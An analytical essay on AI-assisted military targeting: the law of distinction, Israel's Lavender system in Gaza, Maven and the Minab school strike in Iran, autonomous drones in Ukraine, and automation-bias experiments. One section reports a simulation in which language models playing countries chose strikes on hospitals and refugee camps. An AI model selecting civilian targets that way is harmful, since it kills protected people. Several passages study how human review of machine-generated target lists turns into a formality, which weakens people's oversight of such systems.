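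This is reasonable, but it also means expecting more of attackers who have a closer view. A small drone hovering a few metres above the trench is in the infantryman's position. If its camera records a man without a weapon clutching his leg, its users shouldn't be able to use the pilot's excuse just because the software couldn't interpret the picture.

### Can anyone put this into code?

Sharkey argued that robots lack three things they would need to follow the rule of distinction. Their sensors could detect that something was human but not much else. They had too little common sense to understand what was happening around them. And programmers had no usable definition of a civilian, since the Protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.

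Asaro thinks the difficulty comes from the kind of rules involved. The rules of chess specify exactly which moves are legal, whereas the three tests for direct participation are only a guide for someone who already understands the situation. Applying them requires knowing what the act would do to the enemy's plans, what usually happens in that place and what the person acting was trying to achieve.

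Parts of this are out of date. In 2012 Sharkey suspected that machines might manage limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years, but Maven and the SPICE-250 already do some of this. Machine learning also doesn't need a written definition, since a program can learn to recognise a dog from labelled pictures.

However, people have to label the examples that the software learns from. They agree on whether a picture shows a dog, but to label the woman at the window, a lawyer would have to find out what she was doing and why it mattered, and another lawyer might still disagree. There are few such cases, and those from one war may be a poor guide to the next.

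Engineers need labelled cases to test a system as well as to train it. Nobody can show that a program is as good as people at recognising direct participation in hostilities unless people have first judged a large set of cases carefully. Sharkey and Asaro haven't proved that software can never do this, but an army that claims its software can should be able to produce the cases and the test results.

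### Open sea and city streets

The problem of telling combatants from civilians hardly arises when the target is a missile flying towards a ship, because the software doesn't have to judge whether a person is taking a direct part in hostilities. Combat ships don't look much like civilian ones, as *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out, and military aircraft carry devices that identify them to their own side. Even *Robots and respect*, which objects to autonomous weapons for reasons that don't depend on their accuracy, grants that the case for them in restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted.

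These settings are easy only while civilians stay away. The Vincennes was at sea when it shot down the airliner. A weapon that recognises tanks may also hit bulldozers if a building site is nearby. Sharkey noted that the Harpy can identify an enemy radar but can't tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft post or on the roof of a school. Before using such a weapon, a commander has to know what is next to the target and what else in the area might match it.

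Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, makes a similar distinction in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in controlled airspace, but not in close combat on the ground.

In August 2009 Ramos's platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and getting closer. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire. His men hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of them by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

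The soldiers were among the best trained in the US Army, and they had air support and working radios. Since every source supported the same conclusion, Ramos had little reason to look again. He accepts that software might have changed the outcome by comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. But he doesn't want it to make the decision, because "AI computes; it does not judge". A child crouching beside a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or burying a bomb, and Ramos thinks soldiers can weigh the context in ways that software can't.

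His story is a good argument for giving soldiers better tools, but a weaker one for leaving the decision to them, since in this case a person made the judgment and got it wrong. We also can't infer how often software will be wrong from the fact that it only computes. A thermometer doesn't judge whether a child has a fever, but it is more reliable than a hand on the forehead. Ramos needs evidence that soldiers can tell combatants from civilians on a city street better than software can, or a moral reason for a person to decide even if they can't.

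### Can a score express doubt?

To work in a city street, a weapon needs some way to withhold fire when a person's status is in doubt. The treaty requires that such a person be presumed a civilian. The Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025) calls this rule straightforward and protective, but it is hard to program.

If any doubt ruled out an attack, soldiers could hardly ever attack anyone. If they only had to think a man was more likely than not a fighter, an army could follow the rule even though nearly half the people it killed were civilians. With a threshold of 95%, one in twenty of those killed could still be civilians. The Lieber Institute recalls that even lawyers who pressed the Pentagon in 2016 to accept the rule conceded that it might be hard to say "how much doubt is too much doubt".

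*Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) argues against treating the required certainty as a single threshold, partly because armed forces don't choose targets that way. That seems right, since a soldier under fire shouldn't need the same degree of certainty as a planner with a week to spare. But somebody has to choose a number for Arkin's governor before anyone knows what the robot will meet.

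A single number also leaves out how much evidence lies behind it. Suppose one man resembles ten people from earlier cases, nine of whom turned out to be fighters, and another resembles 1,000 people, of whom 900 were. Both get a score of 90%. Adding one civilian to each group lowers the first man's score to 82% but barely changes the second man's. A careful officer would want to know how much evidence supports a score before approving a strike.

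A model can be wrong with high confidence when its training data contains nothing like the case at hand. If it was never trained on anything resembling a wedding where guests fire rifles into the air, it will still score how likely the guests are to be combatants, and that score may be high.

Engineers can improve on this by having the program report a range instead of one figure, treat disagreement between several models as a warning, or answer "unknown". Arkin's robot, which tries to get a better view when it is uncertain, comes closer to the duty to verify than a program that only accepts or rejects. Software can flag some kinds of uncertainty, mainly those its designers planned for. But an operator who sees children's bicycles outside the two-storey house may start to doubt the whole report, even if the name and address are correct and nobody told him to look for bicycles.

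### Language models choosing targets

The errors so far come from mistaking one kind of person or object for another. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested whether language models would choose civilian targets even when the targets were correctly labelled. He ran 90 simulated crises, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. In each, a single model played six countries for 14 turns, and every country could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as a power station, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

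| Model | Average civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 3.47 | about two-thirds |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1.50 | about one-third |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 0.90 | about one-sixth |

The countries could take up to 252 actions in total in each simulation, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1% of the time. Each model ran 30 simulations, so the averages are rough, and only the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically clear. The average expected death toll of a strike on a civilian or mixed-use target rose from 16.5 people in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

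Drinkall notes that a list with so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. He had no human players for comparison, and he tested ordinary public models, not military versions. The makers have since replaced all three models, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would do this.

The results still cast doubt on one of Arkin's claims. He listed the reasons why people kill civilians in war, including revenge, punishment and military usefulness, and wrote that such thinking was alien to AI and likely to remain so. Yet these models picked a refugee camp without fear or anger, whatever led them to do so. Arkin was writing about robots that follow rules written by engineers, while language models learn from what people have written, including a great deal about war.

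A program like the ethical governor would have blocked every one of these civilian strikes, because the simulation labelled each target as a hospital or a refugee camp. It would not have protected the farm labourers in Barisha, if that is what they were, because no label identified them as civilians.

### Fewer errors, more strikes

Even a system with a lower error rate than soldiers can kill more civilians if the army carries out more strikes with it. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 strikes and choose the wrong target in 10% of them, so they hit ten wrong targets. If software cuts the error rate to 5% but the army now carries out 1,000 strikes, it hits 50 wrong targets. To keep the number at ten, the army would have to cut the error rate to 1%.

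This doesn't show that the army should have kept the old method, because the 1,000 strikes also hit 950 lawful targets, compared with 90 before. If winning the war required hitting 950 lawful targets, soldiers with a 10% error rate would have needed about 1,056 strikes and hit about 106 wrong targets, so using the software avoided more than 50 wrong hits. But if the army would otherwise have made only 100 strikes, and carried out the rest because the software made them quick and easy, it hit 40 more wrong targets than it would have without the software.

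The law of targeting handles this poorly because it applies to each attack separately. Each of the 1,000 strikes could satisfy the rules on verification and proportionality, and each operator could truthfully say that his target was more likely to be correct than under the old system. But nobody involved has to ask whether the additional strikes justified the additional mistakes.

The increase in speed may be much larger than tenfold. The figures an official gave Katrina Manson for Maven imply a fiftyfold gain. If the number of strikes also rose fiftyfold, the error rate would have to fall to a fiftieth of its previous level to keep the number of wrong targets the same. To know whether it has, an army would need to investigate its strikes, count the mistakes, and have comparable figures for soldiers working without the software. Surveys of soldiers' attitudes and one platoon leader's memory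 of a bad day in Khost don't provide those figures.

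## What does its use in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran show?

The wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran have tested parts of this technology on a large scale. In Gaza and Iran, people approved targets that software helped produce. In Ukraine, radio jamming gives both sides a reason to let drones select targets themselves. Much of the evidence about Gaza and Iran comes from anonymous officers and officials, and the armed forces involved dispute some of it and refuse to discuss the rest.

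### Gaza

After Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military used two main programs to propose targets in Gaza. The Gospel marks buildings that the army believes militants operate from, while Lavender marks people. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the military publicly credited the Gospel with finding enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. By mid-December 2023 Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, and the military said it had selected many of them with AI.

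The main public account of Lavender is *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli publication +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. The reporters interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. According to the officers, Lavender scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked 37,000 people.

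A third program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked people and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home. The army found it easier to locate a man at home than at a military post, and usually struck at night, when his family was there too.

In earlier wars, the army had reserved strikes on private homes for senior commanders. Officers prepared each strike by hand, cross-checking the evidence of the man's rank, finding his address and working out when he was home. In October 2023 the army decided to extend these strikes to every member of Hamas's military wing. It did not know who most of the junior members were, so it used Lavender to identify them.

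About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. After that, officers could accept the list without examining the evidence behind a name. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each. He checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings, and said he contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". At B.'s speed, 100 analysts could review all 37,000 names in about two hours.

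Commanders also decided in advance how many civilians a strike could kill. One officer said the limit for a junior militant was 20 in the first weeks, and another said it was 15. For senior commanders the army sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths, and one source said it authorised about 300 to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander. By comparison, Peter Gersten, a US general who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State, said his limit for a low-level commander was typically zero and that he had needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15. For junior targets the Israeli army preferred unguided bombs, which usually destroyed the whole house, because guided ones were expensive.

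The 90% in the sample measures precision. If it had held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been false positives. There are two reasons to think the real number was higher. First, the staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's ministries, police and civil defence. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

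The other reason is that the threshold changed. B. said that superiors shouted at his colleagues for more targets, and that on days without enough high-scoring names they attacked people with lower scores. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the list came to include many police officers and civil defence workers. A random sample of several hundred names can estimate precision to within a few percentage points, but the estimate applies only to the list the sample came from.

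The 20-second check could not catch the most common mistake, which, according to B., happened when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. The new owner was male, so he passed the check, and the army bombed him at home with his family. On several occasions the army bombed a house when the marked man was not there, because nobody had confirmed his location just before the strike.

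B. still defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is close to Arkin's argument that machines do not act out of revenge. But another officer, D., thought the limits on civilian deaths were so loose that they had "an element of revenge". If D. is right, using a machine that cannot feel anger did little to protect the families, because angry people had set the rules for using Lavender's lists.

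The Israeli military rejects most of this account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives require analysts to examine every target independently, that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike, and that most of its munitions are precision-guided.

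Parts of the two accounts are compatible. The military described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did, and busy people can easily ignore a rule. But the two sides contradict each other about whether Lavender makes predictions. On this point, +972 Magazine has more than anonymous testimony, because it obtained slides and footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of an AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. He described a program, used in May 2021, that rates people by how closely they resemble known militants. He said that his team chose the threshold, and stressed that people make the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence that the army had such a tool, but not of how carelessly anyone used it in late 2023. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compared the two accounts, observed that the military does not seem to deny using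 technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The officers' accounts, which +972 Magazine shared with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024), are harder to check. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, points out that nobody can fully test such claims without access to the military's systems.

The officers' dates also do not quite agree. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two at the start of the war, yet the army began accepting Lavender's lists without checks about two weeks in. Another said the army put everyone Lavender had marked into the tracking programs only some weeks later. The 37,000 is therefore the number of people marked and can't be used as a count of people attacked.

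Later work is broadly consistent with what the officers said but doesn't confirm the details. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI's analyst, who at first expected the Gospel to play a limited role, concluded that the military had used AI more for speed than accuracy. The Associated Press has since documented a different weakness, errors in the machine translation of intercepted Arabic.

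### Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They planned many of these strikes with the Maven Smart System. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the software matched targets with the units best placed to hit them and also drew up plans of attack, including the direction of approach, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

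Reports disagree about the software's role in proposing targets. The Decoder reports that the language model Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US forces involved, said that humans made the final decisions about what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

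The places US forces struck that morning included the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The school had just announced that it was closing because of the war, and many children were still waiting for their parents when the first missile hit. A second hit soon after. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Early tolls were higher, such as at least 175 in The Intercept (2026), while the local prosecutor's final count was 156.

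The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Some time between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, a fence went up between the school and the base. The school gained three public entrances, a sports field on the asphalt, and walls painted blue and pink. Air Force Times, citing Reuters, noted that it also had its own website. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still listed the building as part of the base, and officers at US Central Command used those records to create the coordinates for the strike.

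Analysts had recorded the alterations at the site in 2019, but in a system with no connection to the main targeting database. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises the fullest reconstruction, a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026 that reported this and drew on more than two dozen current and former US officials. NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used satellite images that were seven years old and did not show the school. This is puzzling, because an image that old would date from about 2019, and a commercial image from 2018 already showed the painted walls and a football pitch.

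People had also removed safeguards that might have caught the mistake. The Trump administration's order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise the targets. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, had cut about 90% of the Pentagon staff who worked on reducing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No such specialist reviewed the Minab site, though the rules did not require this. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit targets planned in advance is different from deciding quickly in combat. The distinction matters for the duty to verify. Kunce's Marines had seconds to judge the man with the shoe, while the planners were preparing to start a war whose timing their own side had chosen.

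Nobody has shown publicly that an AI system chose the school or mistook it for a military building. Officials allege that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, and no published finding rules that out. According to Bloomberg's sources, the school was entered into Maven under its old classification and then appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Some Central Command staff had expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had failed.

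In March, sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working with old information. Bloomberg's later account is compatible with this, because some people could have failed to correct the record while others relied on the software to detect the error. CNN's reporting is harder to reconcile with these accounts. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The alerts may have come from a program other than Maven, or reached different people. But if CNN is right, a lack of automatic warnings was not the whole problem.

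Bad data and bad software are different faults with different remedies. A planner with a paper map and the same database entry could have picked the same building. In 1999, before Maven existed, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the United States said its planners had mistaken for a Yugoslav military supply office. Improving the model that recognises objects would not have corrected the entry for Minab, but comparing the entry with a recent photograph might have. The software would be at fault if it had received correct information and still marked the school, or if it had failed to run a check its makers had promised. The 2019 note falls between the two, because the correct information existed but the systems did not share it.

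Palantir has reportedly since changed its software so that it re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. That could help in a case like Minab, although new photographs alone may not be enough. In a later simulation, some language models marked the school as a target even in pictures from 2024 and 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. The simulation is not evidence of what caused the strike.

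The US government has been slow to give its own account. President Trump claimed that Iran had hit the school, but the military's preliminary inquiry attributed the strike to an American "targeting error", officials told The Intercept. A formal investigation followed, and Michigan Public (2026) reported that it would include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Central Command declined to discuss any role for AI while the investigation was open, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July the Associated Press (2026) found that there was still no final accounting. In October, officials said that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until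 after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a strike on the city of Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission's report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. On Minab, the mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence". Human Rights Watch (2026) had already argued in March that the Minab strike could not be called a blameless mistake. Neither conclusion depends on how much AI was involved, because Article 57 places the duty to verify on the people who plan or decide upon an attack,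 whatever software they use.

### Ukraine

The officers who planned the first strikes on Iran had working communications and a target list prepared in advance, but a drone pilot in Ukraine may lose contact with his weapon seconds before it hits. The pilot of a typical small attack drone steers it by watching video from its camera and sending commands by radio. A jammer drowns out those commands with noise on the same frequencies.

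Jamming works best close to the target because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. Suppose a drone is ten kilometres from its pilot and 100 metres from a jammer on the target vehicle. If the two transmitters are equally powerful and nothing blocks either signal, the jammer's signal at the drone is (10,000 / 100)² = 10,000 times as strong as the pilot's. Hills and buildings can also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. The link is therefore most likely to fail just as the pilot needs to make the final corrections.

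Some drones send video and receive commands through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind them. Radio jammers cannot block this link, so the pilot stays in control. The fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range.

The alternative is terminal guidance. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and software on the drone then follows that part of the picture and steers the drone into it. Under the ICRC's definition, this is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has selected the target. But once the link is gone, the pilot cannot correct the software if the vehicle passes behind a bus and the software starts following the bus, or call off the attack if the crew climb out with their hands up.

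Stronger jamming makes even this arrangement fail. If the link drops before the camera is close enough to show a vehicle clearly, the pilot cannot mark it as a target. The drone can then turn back, crash or search for a target itself. An army that chooses the third option has an autonomous weapon, though it may never have decided to acquire one.

Russia and Ukraine have both used drones controlled through optical fibres, and software that follows a target someone has already marked is an established technique. Claims that drones find their own targets should be treated more cautiously. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to exaggerate what their software does, and one that advertises such a drone may have tested it only on an open range, against vehicles with nothing similar nearby. Combat video can't confirm the claims, because a strike on a tank looks the same whether a pilot marked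 the tank or the software found it. An investigator would need the drone's records to see whether the pilot or the software selected the target and when the link to the pilot failed, but armies have military reasons to keep those records secret.

Even a drone that finds tanks reliably would have trouble with discrimination in the war in Ukraine, because both sides use Soviet-designed vehicles and recognising a tank's type does not show whose it is. A drone can also steer perfectly towards the wrong target. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) saw in Minab a danger already familiar from semi-autonomous warfare.

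### Permissive orders and fast software

The software's mistakes may explain only a small part of the civilian deaths in Gaza, so those deaths may be a poor measure of what AI does to civilians in war. One of +972 Magazine's sources, A., gave the example of a house containing one Hamas member and ten civilians. Suppose an army bombs 100 such houses, everyone inside dies, and Lavender correctly identified 90 of the 100 targeted men. The strikes kill 90 fighters and 1,010 civilians, including the ten misidentified men. If Lavender had been right every time, they would have killed 100 fighters and 1,000 civilians. If the army had left out the ten houses where Lavender was wrong, 900 civilians would still have died.

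A.'s house is only an illustration, but wherever commanders accept many civilian deaths for each target, changing the orders can save far more people than correcting the list. B. said that when the army cut the number of civilian deaths it would accept from 15 to five, attacking became really difficult, because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was home. The limit later rose again. Nothing in his account suggests that the software changed in the meantime. This is one officer's recollection, but it is the nearest thing in these wars to a comparison in which the orders changed and the software did not.

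The software still mattered, because it let the army apply those orders on a large scale. If an army can name and locate only a few dozen militants, a rule that allows 20 civilian deaths per militant applies to only a few dozen strikes. Lavender supplied tens of thousands of names, and "Where's Daddy?" tracked thousands of people at once. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

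The number of civilians killed is the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of civilians killed in each. If software makes ten times as many strikes possible and looser orders make each one ten times as deadly, the toll rises a hundredfold. Either change alone would have raised it tenfold. The deaths beyond those the two changes would have caused separately required both, so there is no correct way to divide them between the programmers and the commanders.

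The Iranian case offers even less basis for comparison. Minab is one closely studied failure among more than 1,000 targets on the first day, which is not enough to calculate an error rate. News organisations reported damage to other civilian sites, but such reports are not a full count of wrong targets, and there was no matching campaign without Maven. The staff cuts, the hurry and the old record all preceded the strike, so investigators could explain every step that led to the strike on the school and still not know whether Maven makes such mistakes more or less common.

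The cases show more about human approval. The armed forces say that people made the final decisions in both Gaza and Iran. But by B.'s account, the person approving a target checked only that the target was male. At Minab, the planners used the same false entry that had gone into Maven, so their agreement with Maven's recommendation did not protect the children.

It is less clear why the people in charge did not check the targets more carefully. B. knew of a test that put Lavender's precision at 90%, and his superiors were shouting for more targets. He might have skipped the checks because he trusted the software or because his superiors left him no time for them. The two influences occur together in a war, but an experiment on how people use a machine's advice can vary one while holding the other constant.

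## Do people who act on a machine's advice still judge for themselves?

B., the Israeli officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, may have trusted Lavender or had no time to doubt it. Psychologists call the first possibility automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without giving enough weight to contrary evidence. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable than one's own judgement.

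Researchers have measured whether operators follow a machine's wrong advice, whether they feel responsible for the result, and whether other people hold them responsible. The three don't always occur together.

### When following the machine makes sense

Deferring to a machine isn't always a bias. Suppose an operator has to decide whether a man is a fighter or a civilian. The operator's own judgement is right with probability *p* and the machine's with probability *q*, and they make their mistakes independently. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the operator is:

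*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)]

If the operator is right 70% of the time and the machine 90%, the operator is right in about 21% of their disagreements, so he should usually defer to the machine. If the machine is no better than a coin toss, he is right in 70% of them and should keep his own view.

But these are averages, and the operator may know something about this particular house. If he has seen evidence of a family that makes him 97% sure the target is wrong, there is about a 78% chance that he is right and a 22% chance that the machine is, but an operator with automation bias would still approve the strike.

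The formula also assumes that the operator and the machine don't make the same mistakes, so it wouldn't apply at Minab, where the planners and Maven relied on the same outdated record.

### Why operators defer

An operator with little time can't complete the checks that might reveal a mistake. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, summarise earlier research suggesting that time pressure and complexity may make human oversight of military AI "more formal than meaningful". The role of time pressure in Gaza is disputed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required.

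Workload has a similar effect. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviewed research from medicine, journalism, defence and other fields, and found that detailed explanations of a machine's advice can backfire, because overloaded users stop working through them and accept the conclusion. Too many warnings can have the opposite effect and make users ignore them all, including important ones.

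Operators also learn to trust a system that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If a system is right 99% of the time, an operator who carefully checks 50 of its targets has about a 61% chance of finding no mistakes. He may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time, and then miss a mistake in the next batch. If nobody investigates the strikes afterwards, he may not find out about it.

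An operator is also easier to blame for overruling the system than for following it. If he rejects a recommended target and the man later kills soldiers, the records will show who made that decision. If he approves the target and a family dies, he can say that the system recommended it and that everyone else was approving such targets too. Experiments can't easily reproduce this pressure to agree, because participants don't answer to a commander or risk their careers.

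### The Patriot and the Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment meant to recognise friendly aircraft. People also contributed, because standard practice was to rely on the system's automated settings.

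The crews couldn't see the aircraft and had to work from symbols on a screen, but they could have known that coalition aircraft were constantly overhead while Iraq's air force stayed on the ground. Any alarm was therefore more likely to be false, just as a target list is more likely to be wrong when few fighters are left. This gave the crews a reason to look for confirmation before firing. But a crew that waits while a real missile approaches may be killed, along with the people it is supposed to protect.

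The Vincennes crew made the opposite mistake in July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, flew towards it from a nearby airport. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. They shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. At the very least, the ship's own data showed the aircraft climbing while men in the control room reported that it was descending towards them.

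Training soldiers to be more suspicious of machines might have saved the airmen in 2003, but it would not have saved the passengers in 1988. The crews needed to know when their equipment was likely to be wrong.

### Random advice about whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested how easily bad advice could change people's minds. The researchers told participants they were controlling an armed drone and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each image as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian.

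After participants had answered and rated their confidence, a robot gave its opinion. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but they didn't know that its advice was random. The researchers ran the experiment first in a laboratory with 135 people, then online with 423.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
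| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, a life-sized humanoid robot was no more persuasive than the same robot projected on a screen. Online, people reversed their answers 67.9% of the time with an animated humanoid and 65.1% of the time with a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box.

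Participants still used some of their own judgement. When the robot disagreed, they were less likely to change their answer if it was correct, or if changing it meant treating people they had marked as civilians as enemies. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer despite the robot's objection were initially about 66% confident, compared with about 49% for those who changed it. But when the robot agreed, people's confidence rose by about 16 points, even though its agreement gave them no information.

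Holbrook and colleagues describe this as a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI, and suggest that participants might have noticed that the robot disagreed with them half the time. That expects a lot of participants, because a robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a typical laboratory participant in about four of the 12 rounds, and the random one disagreed in six. Nobody could confidently tell the two apart from so few rounds, especially since the researchers never revealed the right answers. The participants' mistake was to assume, without evidence, that the robot was better than they were. Online participants rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85.

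### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether the advice was right.

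People who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% of the time for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those who had got every practice round right gave way to the AI 18% of the time, compared with just over 25% for those who had got them all wrong.

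These figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure how much the advice influenced people, not how much harm it did. The participants also had little judgement of their own to give up, because they could barely tell the aircraft apart. They got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, or 53%, when guessing would have given about 50%.

### What happened with cadets

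In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original 2022 survey who had also been to university and were no older than 25. This time they looked only at the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, and counted how often people changed their answers to follow an AI that was wrong. The cadets did so in 3.9% of their rounds with an AI adviser, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

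Those percentages understate the problem because they appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice, their model estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Even these rates understate the effect, since wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right. If people's first answers were about as accurate as in practice (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), wrong advice overturned roughly one in nine of the cadets' correct answers and one in three of the public's.

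The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably misleading. The AI was right in only about half the rounds, so the groups would have had to reject about nine in ten pieces of correct advice. More likely, the researchers counted advice as followed only if someone changed their answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer when the AI agreed would then count as having rejected the advice.

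The difference in automation bias is more convincing, and it remained when the researchers controlled for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The cadets also seem to have rightly paid attention to how well an adviser had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in training, but it hardly mattered whether the adviser was human. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain this, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The academy selects its students, and the cadets had three more years to get used to AI than the comparison group.

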